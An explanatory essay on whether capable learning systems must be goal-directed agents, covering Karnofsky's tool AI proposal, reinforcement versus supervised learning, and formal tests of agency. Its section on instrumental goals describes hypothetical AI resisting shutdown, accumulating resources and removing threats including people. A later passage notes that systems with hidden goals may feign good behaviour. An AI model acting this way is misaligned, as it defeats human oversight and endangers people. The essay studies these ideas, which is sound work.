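# Must Capable Learning Systems Be Agents? Learning from Feedback and Goal-Directed Agency

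## What do learning from feedback, tools and agents mean?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that selects its outputs for their expected effects on the world. A robot that turns left because its internal map predicts that this will lead to its charger is an agent, but a program that labels photographs is not. People who study the risks of AI have long disagreed about whether the most capable systems must be agents. Some argue that every sufficiently hard problem becomes a problem of learning by trial and reward, so the best systems will pursue goals. Others hold that a system can predict, reason and learn what people value at a very high level without pursuing any goal. The debate took its present shape in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He proposed that advanced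 AI could work as a tool, which computes and displays answers and leaves every action to people.

### Models, losses and rewards

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the function's adjustable numbers. For example, a model might predict a house's price by multiplying the floor area by one parameter and adding a second. Language models have far more parameters; the one described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion.

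Training changes a system's parameters to improve its outputs, which requires some way of scoring them. The score can be a loss, which measures error and which training tries to reduce, or a reward, which measures success and which training tries to increase. Both are feedback in the broad sense, meaning any signal that scores a system's output and is used to change the system.

In supervised learning, developers train a model on a fixed set of examples, each of which comes with its correct output. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, use character recognition as their illustration. The input is a tiny image, eight pixels by eight, and the correct output is one of 95 printable characters. The loss on one image is 0 if the model outputs the right character and 1 if it does not. Over N examples, training looks for a model h with a low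 average loss,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(y_i, h(x_i)),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct character and $L$ the loss. The real aim is accuracy on new images of the same sort. A model that memorised all N examples would have a perfect average and could still fail on the next letter.

Pretraining is the stage at which a language model acquires most of its knowledge of text. Developers adjust the model to predict each next piece of text in a very large fixed collection of writing from what precedes it. Given "The kettle is on the", the model outputs a probability for every possible next piece, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually follows. If the next piece is "stove" and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7. If the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. The procedure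 works like supervised learning, except that nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers.

Reinforcement learning applies where nobody can supply correct outputs but somebody can score attempts. Barto and Dietterich compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading measures how good the present spot is but doesn't show where to find a better one. Two bars may be the best reception in the neighbourhood or the worst, so the walker has to try several places to find out. Formally, the aim is to find the location $x^*$ that maximises an unknown reward function $R$. A walker who remembers the good spots can go straight to them next time, and Barto and Dietterich treat this combination of search and memory as the core of the method. Researchers call the learned rule that maps inputs to outputs a policy, whether or not the system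 has goals.

Supervised learning and learning from reward differ in two ways that matter for the question of agency. First, supervised feedback contains the right answer regardless of the model's output, whereas a reward scores only what the system tried and does not show whether something else would have scored better. Second, a system learning from reward can affect what it faces next. A program learning noughts and crosses changes the board it will face a turn later, and a weak opening can cost it the game, so it can earn more reward by steering towards favourable positions. A character recogniser working through a fixed list of images cannot influence its inputs in this way, because it gets the same next image whether or not it mistakes a 7 for a 1.

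The two differences often go together, but they don't have to. A developer can reward a language model for correct answers to a fixed list of mathematics problems. The reward then doesn't contain the answer, and yet no answer changes which problem comes next. (Inside a single long answer the situation is different again, because every word the model outputs becomes part of the input from which it computes the next word.)

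### From pretraining to software agents

Developers of current language models use all of these methods in sequence. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), choosing the first 15 trillion mainly for variety and the last 5 trillion mainly for quality. It then used supervised training on curated examples, followed by reinforcement learning on a wide mix of tasks, including reasoning, coding, chat and tool use. The company also trained more than ten specialist models and used them as teachers for the main one. This last stage doesn't fit neatly into the textbook division, because the main model's own outputs determined which text it trained on, but the teachers supplied guidance at every token instead of a single score at the end.

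*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides reinforcement learning for language models into two kinds. In the older kind, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score outputs by how much people would prefer them. Training then adjusts the language model to produce outputs that score higher. The newer kind rewards results that a program can check, such as an answer that matches the known solution or code that passes its tests, and it is now the dominant approach for reasoning models and for systems that act. When the reward depends on the result of a whole attempt, such as a complete proof, the method is called outcome training. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed in its work on the R1 model that rewards for correct answers in the right format were enough to produce elaborate written reasoning, without any data on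 human preferences.

A trained model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model and handles its outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness and defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program. The scaffold sends the model a description of the fault, and the model outputs a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs the command and adds the resulting error message to the model's next input. The model then outputs a change to the code, and the scaffold applies it. The loop repeats, with no person approving each step, until the tests pass or time runs out. A model that runs in such a loop, with tools and permission to act, is a software agent.

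The name "agent" can be confusing. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as things that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their policy. This describes the loop well, but it doesn't require the model inside to select its outputs for their expected effects. A software agent may or may not be an agent in that stronger, goal-directed sense.

### Karnofsky's two programs

Karnofsky wrote before any of this machinery existed. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, a charity that expected advanced AI to maximise some quantity and wanted to make sure it would be a quantity compatible with human interests. Among Karnofsky's objections was that the institute simply assumed such an AI would be an agent. He set out the alternative as a pair of short programs, which in paraphrase run:

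A tool uses the data D to compute the action A that would maximize a quantity P. It then displays A, along with A's likely effects and the other good options.

AGENT
1. From the data D, compute the action A that would make P largest.
2. Carry out A.
```

The first lines are identical, so a tool in this sense can be as good as an agent at finding effective actions. The two differ only in what they do with the result.

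Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program treats an ignored route as a failure, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick the driver into following one. If the same calculation controlled a car's steering, the program would be an agent. He thought nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily be set to do so. IBM's Watson, for example, answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its candidate answers and their scores instead.

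Karnofsky distinguished this proposal from an "oracle", which other writers had pictured as an AI with its own goals that people lock in a box and question. A tool has no goals of its own, so there is nothing to confine. He also addressed the worry that a good calculation might need more data, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. The tool program treats its data, D, as fixed. If more data would help, it can display a recommendation to collect some, and a person decides whether to do so.

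The proposal works only if programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, a condition Karnofsky stated openly. He suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any. Current systems partly meet the condition, because the scaffold determines whether the program displays the model's output or executes it, and a developer can easily change that. But the calculation itself comes from training rather than from code a programmer wrote, so whether it amounts to a plain search over D for the sake of P, followed by a plain report, depends on what training put into the parameters. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* objects to the proposal for a different reason, arguing that agents would outperform tools even at answering questions.

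### Instrumental goals

People worried about catastrophe care whether a system has goals because of an argument that very different goals lead to similar instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with another goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considered a robot built only to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would act to prevent that. It would also try to acquire resources, since nearly any goal is easier to reach with more of them. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes such tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list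 includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals unaltered and gaining resources. Even a superintelligence that valued only calculating the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to gather resources without limit and remove possible threats, which could include people. Bostrom noted that the reason for self-preservation depends on having a goal that extends into the future, and that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks easy ways of getting resources or faces rivals of similar power.

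Every step of that reasoning assumes that the system already has a goal. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by acting in the world, and Karnofsky objected that this definition assumed the point in dispute. The chess robot's reasons for resisting the off switch do not apply to a system without goals, so developers could have much of the benefit of advanced AI without this hazard only if a system can be highly capable without pursuing goals. Other hazards, such as wrong answers and misuse, would remain either way. Karnofsky called tools dangerous, though much less so than agents.

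### Training, goal pursuit and deployment

Arguments about tools and agents often conflate three separate questions: how developers trained a system, whether the system pursues goals, and whether people deploy it to take actions.

How a model is trained does not determine how it is used. A mathematician can use an outcome-trained model purely as a tool, reading its proofs and deciding alone what to do with them. A programmer can take a model that has only been pretrained and put it in a scaffold that lets it send emails. Acting does not even require learning, since the route planner wired to the steering could be entirely handwritten code.

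It is harder to infer from a system's training or deployment whether it pursues goals. Reinforcement learning uses rewards for results to change a system's parameters, but the resulting policy might be either a set of habits that happened to score well or a search for whatever brings the result about. The two could produce identical outputs on familiar problems. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, yet the text it uses comes from people who pursue goals, and a model that predicts such text well might come to contain planning that no designer specified. Writers on the subject call goal-directed behaviour that arises without being designed implicit agency. Deployment is also a poor guide, because a software agent may only follow a fixed routine, while a system that only displays answers might select them for their effect on the reader. Anyone can check Karnofsky's two programs for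 goal pursuit by reading the second line, but a network with 550 billion learned numbers has no such line, so researchers have tried to devise exact tests of agency.

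## When does a trained system count as pursuing a goal?

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "agent". Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, note that definitions vary with field and purpose, and that some broad ones let in thermostats and even soap bubbles. One way to compare the main candidates is to run them all on the same few systems:

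- A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature.
- AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories after supervised training on labelled examples.
- DQN, from 2015, learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the pixels on the screen, its outputs are joystick and button moves, and its reward is the change in the score.
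- A route planner searches a map that programmers gave it and displays the fastest route.
- A language model has gone through pretraining and nothing else.

Reinforcement learning researchers call whatever they train an agent, so the label is not evidence that DQN has plans. They were already using the word this way by the 1990s, long before anyone trained networks as large as today's, so they did not choose it because they had found plans inside such a network. Most people would guess that DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not, and the field's vocabulary encourages that guess. "Policy" is the safer word until somebody has shown how the trained system works.

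### Agency as a matter of learning history

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought of this kind comes from learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions. Let E be a feature of the surroundings, R a type of internal state and B a type of output. An output of type B is an action if:

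1. R-states correlate with E;
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state;
3. it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Butlin gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and pecking in that state brings palatable food, so the bird comes to peck whenever the state occurs. A thermostat fails the second condition because an engineer connected cold to heating. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin grants Dretske the learning requirement but argues that his theory is still too permissive.

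His counterexample is AlexNet. After some training, a particular pattern of activity in the network correlates with photographs of pandas. This pattern causes the network to assign a high probability to "panda", and training preserved that connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Having a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

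Butlin's revision, the "instrumental view", still requires learning but adds two conditions. The process that shapes the system's outputs must use information about how those outputs change later inputs, and it must work to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet's training meets neither condition, because it scores each photograph separately.

DQN's training does both, through a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each move it adjusts the estimate:

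$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α sets the size of each adjustment.

Take a game with two states. In state 1, action a pays 1 and ends the game. Action b pays nothing and leads to state 2, where the only action, c, pays 10 and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.5. Suppose the learner happens to try b and then c. The estimate for b stays at zero, since b paid nothing and state 2 still looks worthless. The estimate for c rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5. The next time the learner tries b, state 2 no longer looks worthless, and the update is

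$$Q(1,b) = 0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0) = 2.25.$$

The estimate for a is 0.5 after one try and cannot exceed 1. A learner that picks the highest estimate will now choose b, a move that has never earned a point by itself. With enough repetitions, the estimate for c approaches 10 and the estimate for b approaches 9. This is instrumental behaviour in Butlin's sense, because training has selected b for what it leads to.

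Butlin doesn't count a route planner as an agent because it doesn't learn, even though its outputs serve a later result. He also excludes systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choices that come next. A version of DQN whose training has permanently stopped is still an agent in his view, since its moves still come from the right kind of process.

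On Butlin's view, pretrained language models do not count as pursuing goals. During pretraining, a model's output never changes the text that comes next, so the model cannot learn from pretraining to choose outputs for their effect on later text. Butlin admits that this is harder to see in ordinary use, where a model writing a long passage works from its own earlier words. Choosing words to set up later ones could then be useful, but pretraining never scored the model for doing so. Even a model that worked out several words ahead would not qualify if it did so only to predict the next word better. Butlin thinks such a model would not need to change much to become an agent, however. A chatbot would be taking instrumental actions if it could predict how a user would reply, evaluate the conversations that might follow and choose its words accordingly.

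A criterion based on history is problematic because it can classify two systems differently even when they behave identically. Suppose a developer records the move DQN makes on every possible screen and trains a second network, by supervised learning, to copy them. Butlin discusses such a mimic and concludes that it isn't an agent, because its training took no account of what the moves led to. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. These conclusions may be right if the question is where behaviour comes from, but they are less helpful for predicting what a system will do, because the copy will do whatever DQN does.

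Butlin's sense of "goal" also differs from the one that matters for instrumental goals. He notes that his account is not about having a goal in mind, nor about the distinction psychologists draw between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. In the two-state game, the trained learner looks up the larger number. It chooses b because of consequences recorded during training, and it doesn't predict outcomes when it moves. Other reinforcement learners do. R-Max, one of Butlin's examples, keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each state, and before every move it calculates the results of possible action sequences a fixed number of steps ahead. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems which search forward with a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons, while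 reinforcement learners in general meet only the conditions for minimal agency.

### Reading goals off behaviour

Dennett's approach ignores a system's history. Taking the "intentional stance" towards a thing means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. Taking what he calls the physical stance instead means predicting its behavior from the laws of physics and what it is made of. A person playing chess against a computer cannot follow its circuits but can safely predict that it will capture an undefended queen. The intentional stance adds nothing for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and a desire to reach the ground does not.

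Philosophers call the general position interpretationism. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains it, to have beliefs and desires is to behave, in speech and otherwise, in ways that make sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. On this view, either DQN and its copy both pursue a goal or neither does, and being artificial does not rule out a system in advance.

The view is harder to apply to language models, because it isn't obvious which desire to attribute. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether models could want to give cooperative responses and believe that their words do so, as we assume people do when they answer questions. He adopts the theory most favourable to this possibility. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the rival view that models, like photocopiers, only pass on content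 that people created. They first defend this view, arguing that even new text may inherit its meaning from human writing, but then find it hard to reconcile with cases where a model's text refers to something new. They use interpretationism to ask whether the models themselves have beliefs, desires and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question into whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act.

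For a model that has only been pretrained, the dispositions seem to be the weaker half of the case for saying it pursues a goal. It will continue a charity appeal if given the opening of one, and a swindler's letter if given the opening of that. If we attribute to the model a desire that predicts the first text well, the same desire will predict the second badly. We could say that the model wants to continue the text as the author would, which fits both cases, but this only restates the training task and doesn't help anyone predict the next sentence.

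Software agents are easier to interpret, because their goals are often written down. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a set of simulated characters, each driven by a language model with a written memory. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the characters considered their goals in a special step when deciding whether to attend to something new. It is therefore reasonable to say that this character wants to plan the party. However, the goal is also a line of text that a programmer could delete without changing the model's parameters.

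Any account that infers goals from behaviour faces a triviality problem, which Rohin Shah pressed in an essay on rational choice. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that a system could always have one that rates its actual history above every other. For example, a broken thermostat that clicks on and off at random perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that exact sequence of clicks and 0 to every other. Since some behaviour is plainly not goal-directed, maximising some utility function cannot show that a system has goals. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this argument is sound but holds that it misses a connection between goal-directed behaviour and the theorems about consistent preferences. Either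 way, a useful test needs some way to exclude utility functions constructed to fit whatever the system did.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do it by comparing two explanations of the same behaviour. A "device" explanation maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less competently. Each explanation assigns a probability to the outputs that an observer has seen. If $M_g$ is the probability under the whole family of agent explanations and $M_d$ the probability under the device explanations, and the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

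$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The families can give simpler explanations more weight, so a utility function that amounts to a list of every click counts for very little.

One experiment compared two kinds of explanation for how a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent explanation said which balloon the triangle was heading for. A device explanation said how it reacted to the cell in front of it, given its last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by odds of roughly 940 to 1. It was still favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because few reactive rules would have led it there at all. The device explanation was strongly favoured when the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall. The rule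 "turn right at a wall" explains the wall-follower's path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does.

The thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues also discuss the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. DQN should also be simpler to describe by its goal. AlexNet probably isn't, because "it wants to give the right label" is only a short description if the right labels are already known, and spelling out what makes a photograph a picture of a panda takes about as much work as describing the classifier.

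### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. They use the rock as an example against the agents-and-devices approach, which looks only at what a system actually does. The rock is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but nobody thinks that is its goal. They add that a single yes-or-no choice is too short for a goal to give a more compact description of it.

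Their example is a mouse on slippery ice, in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice. It should also switch to choosing left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

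The same method can distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that where the mouse lands no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

In the standard cases, whether a system counts as an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. A policy whose training has stopped will generally not adapt, so it is not an agent, but the training process is, because it would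 have produced a different policy in a different environment. They regard this as an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. They therefore disagree with Butlin about the frozen DQN.

Adding the creation process to the test has a drawback. If the process includes people, AlexNet passes too, because its developers would have trained it differently if the labels it produced had caused some unwelcome effect. If it excludes people, neither AlexNet's training nor pretraining passes, because both compare outputs with fixed answers and would produce the same parameters whatever effect the outputs had on the world.

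Kenton and colleagues' test helps clarify what the route planner adapts to. If a bridge on its map is closed, the planner displays another route, so it adapts to changes in what *driving* a route would achieve. But if drivers began to do the opposite of whatever it displayed, it would still display the fastest route. It does not adapt to changes in what *displaying* a route achieves, and displaying routes is the only thing it does. This is almost exactly what Karnofsky wanted from a tool.

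### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They start from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour, and ask how much it helps compared with guessing at random. For a policy π and a utility function U, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

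$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

D stands for each decision, Pa_D for the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. Each policy π^maxent models a system that achieves a particular average level of U and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. These policies cover every level of skill, so an unskilled system can still count as goal-directed. The formula subtracts the score of a random guess from the score of the model that best predicts the system's real choices.

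Their example is another mouse, which sees whether the cheese is to its left or right. Suppose it heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. A blind guess scores log ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice, and one that moves at random gets 0. (So does a mouse at the other extreme get 0.69: one that always runs away from the cheese is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would fix this.)

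The score is also zero for anything the system cannot influence. Harder goals provide more evidence that a system is pursuing them. In a small grid world, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three, because more policies reach a larger target by luck.

Measuring goals over a system's own outputs brings back the triviality problem. With enough utility functions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because one of those functions rewards exactly the outputs it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals over things other than outputs, and they warn that scoring a language model against the text it produces would tell us little.

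Even so, the measure does not separate classifiers from agents in the way Butlin wanted. AlexNet assigns a photograph one of 1,000 labels, and the label is either right or wrong. This is the same structure as the mouse and cheese example, but with 1,000 options instead of two. A perfect classifier would score log 1,000, about 6.9, for the goal of being right, but zero for the goal of influencing what is in the photograph. Similarly, in pretraining, a model can score highly for matching the next word but scores zero for changing what that word is.

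MacDermott and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues' method gives different answers for the same mouse depending on which variables the modeller has marked as changeable. Their own measure avoids this problem but, unlike Kenton and colleagues' method, cannot distinguish a real goal from one that merely coincides with it in familiar conditions. MacDermott and colleagues also concede that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places.

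### Where the criteria disagree

The table collects the verdicts. Some come directly from the works discussed, and the rest apply their definitions to cases they leave out.

| | Dretske | Butlin | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues (finished system alone) | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Borderline | No | High for room temperature |
| AlexNet | Yes | No | Probably not | No | High for correct labels |
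| DQN, training over | Yes | Yes | Probably yes | No | High for game score |
| Route planner | No | No | Probably yes, if drivers obey | Yes for driving, no for displaying | High for travel time, if drivers obey |
| Pretrained language model | Yes | No | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | High for matching text, zero for changing it |

Much of this disagreement arises because the accounts answer different questions. Butlin explains where outputs come from, whereas Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts them. The argument about instrumental goals, however, depends on whether a system would find new means to its end when circumstances changed. A thermostat's behavior can be predicted well by a room-temperature goal, but the thermostat will never stop anyone from unplugging it. A DQN with frozen weights, encountering an off switch for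 the first time, could apply only what it had already learned. Kenton and colleagues' question about the finished system is therefore the most relevant of the five here, and the clearest example of a system that meets their criterion is one that searches ahead when it acts.

Outside observers may be unable to tell whether a system is carrying out such a search. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with a hidden goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal. They therefore combine behavioural tests with attempts to decode a model's plans from its internal activity.

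The pretrained language model is the hardest entry in the table to classify. Its parameters are fixed, like the frozen DQN's, but a person can tell it about a change in words. Suppose a prompt describes a shivering man whose heater an electrician has wired backwards, so that "on" now cools the room. A good model will continue the story with the man switching the heater off. The model has adapted to a change in what an action does, but the action is the man's, and the model has only predicted text. If a scaffold sends the model's output to a real heater, the computation and parameters stay the same, but the whole system now keeps a room warm and changes its behaviour when someone reports that the wiring has changed. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this system is an agent for as long as the prompt describes a man who wants to be warm.

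## Do all hard problems reduce to learning from feedback?

One argument that capable systems must be agents starts from how general reinforcement learning is. Developers can restate any supervised task as a reinforcement task, so it can seem that every hard problem is really a problem of earning reward, and that the best solution will be a system that goes after reward. The restatement itself is sound. Barto and Dietterich note that it takes only a rule that turns smaller losses into larger rewards, and the simplest such rule is a minus sign. In character recognition, the image x is the situation, the model's answer h(x) is its action, and the reward is

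$$r = -L(y, h(x)).$$

The episode ends after one step, and a new image arrives. If D(x) is the frequency of image x, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = -\sum_x D(x)\,L(y, h(x)),$$

which is largest for exactly the models with the smallest expected loss.

Pretraining can be converted in the same way. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes imitation learning as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token and the reward depends on how well the model predicted it. The conversion works only with the right choice of action. Suppose "The kettle is on the" continues with "stove" 60% of the time and "hob" 40%. If the action is to name one word and the reward is 1 for a match, the best policy is to say "stove" every time. If the action is to state a probability for every word, and the reward is the logarithm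 of the probability given to the word that follows, the best policy is to state 60% and 40%. Only this second version is equivalent to pretraining.

In his Arbital essay *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling any training "reinforcement learning" if the algorithm receives its objective as numerical rewards. Actions can be cognitive, such as allocating memory or forming an internal representation. The environment is whatever computes the rewards, such as a board game, a human reviewer or a program that checks logical formulas. Most of modern machine learning fits this definition. Christiano wanted a name for a broad category and knew that his usage was unusual. If we adopt it, every hard problem we can train a system to solve becomes a reinforcement learning problem almost by definition, so we learn very little about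 the trained systems from that claim.

### What a label is worth

Barto and Dietterich doubt that anyone would want to make the conversion, because it makes a supervised problem harder. For example, if a supervised learner mistakes a handwritten 7 for a 1, it receives the label 7. A learner that gets a reward of 1 for the right digit and 0 for a wrong one finds out only that the image isn't a 1, which leaves nine possibilities.

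If the ten digits are equally likely and the learner can't yet tell them apart, the label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information. The reward for a blind guess carries about 0.47 bits, because it is usually zero. With 1,000 categories, as in AlexNet's task, the label carries about 10 bits and the reward about 0.011, so one label provides as much information as roughly 870 blind guesses. The difference shrinks as the learner improves. Once it has narrowed an image down to a 1 or a 7, either kind of feedback provides one bit.

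This arithmetic helps explain why developers pretrain language models before training them with rewards. Patel points out that outcome rewards supply roughly one bit per episode, and an episode can run to tens of thousands of tokens. He thinks nobody could have trained a model from scratch to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with these rewards alone, because the model first needed enough knowledge from human text to get some answers right.

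### From rewards back to labels

Barto and Dietterich deny that the conversion works in reverse. Their example is a program that learns to steer a car by copying a good driver. Its training data contains only positions that a good driver gets into. Sooner or later the program makes a small mistake and puts its right wheels over the edge of the road. The data doesn't cover this situation, so the car may crash. Even a program that is right in 99.99% of the driver's situations can still fail badly because of one error. A reinforcement learner experiences the results of its own mistakes, so it can learn to stay away from the edge. It can also surpass its teachers. After the program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by reinforcement, human experts changed how they played certain positions.

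A reduction in this direction does exist, but it assumes a great deal. Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, turn a task of T steps into T classification problems. In the problem for step t, the input is everything that has happened so far and the "label" is an action. Each action's score is the total reward that would follow if every later action were perfect. The regret of a policy is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Langford and Zadrozny prove that it is exactly the sum of the regrets on the separate problems:

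$$\rho(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t.$$

In the earlier game, action a gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while action b gives no reward and leads to a second state where action c gives 10. If that second state also has an action d that gives 4, a player who chooses b and then d earns 4 instead of 10. The first choice loses nothing, since perfect play after b would still have earned 10, and the second choice loses 6. The losses from the two choices add up to the whole shortfall.

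Setting up the first of these problems, however, requires knowing that b is worth 10, which a reinforcement learner has to learn through trials. Langford and Zadrozny say they are not claiming that reinforcement learning is classification, because their reduction does not solve the problem of working out which past actions led to a reward. They suggest a few ways to get the training examples, such as asking a human expert. The expert has to guide the system through up to T steps for each of the T problems, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the expert's work.

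Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, describe how learners can produce the examples themselves. Many reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between finding good data and imitating it. A crude version runs a noisy copy of the current policy, keeps the 10% of attempts with the highest reward, and trains on those as if an expert had supplied them. Another version relabels failures. When a robot arm misses its target, its attempt is still a perfect demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended up. In both cases the imitation is ordinary supervised learning, and the hard part is finding good data to imitate.

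In computer science, reducing problem A to problem B means showing that a method for solving B would also solve A. Reducing classification to reinforcement learning therefore shows that a sufficiently good reinforcement learning method could train classifiers. It doesn't show that this would be the best way to train them, or anything about what goes on inside a classifier. If it proved that every good classifier is internally an agent, then Langford and Zadrozny's reduction in the other direction, from reinforcement learning to classification, would prove that every game-playing agent is internally a classifier.

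Suppose AlexNet's developers had written "reward" instead of "loss" and flipped the sign. The same calculations would have produced the same parameters, so the network would label photographs the same way. Butlin's criterion would still exclude it, because its answer to one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph it receives. Christiano himself thinks supervised learning is distinctive mainly because the information the algorithm receives doesn't depend on what it does. Gwern Branwen's claim that hard problems become reinforcement learning problems therefore needs evidence about which methods work best, since the reduction alone can't support it.

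### Intelligence defined as earning reward

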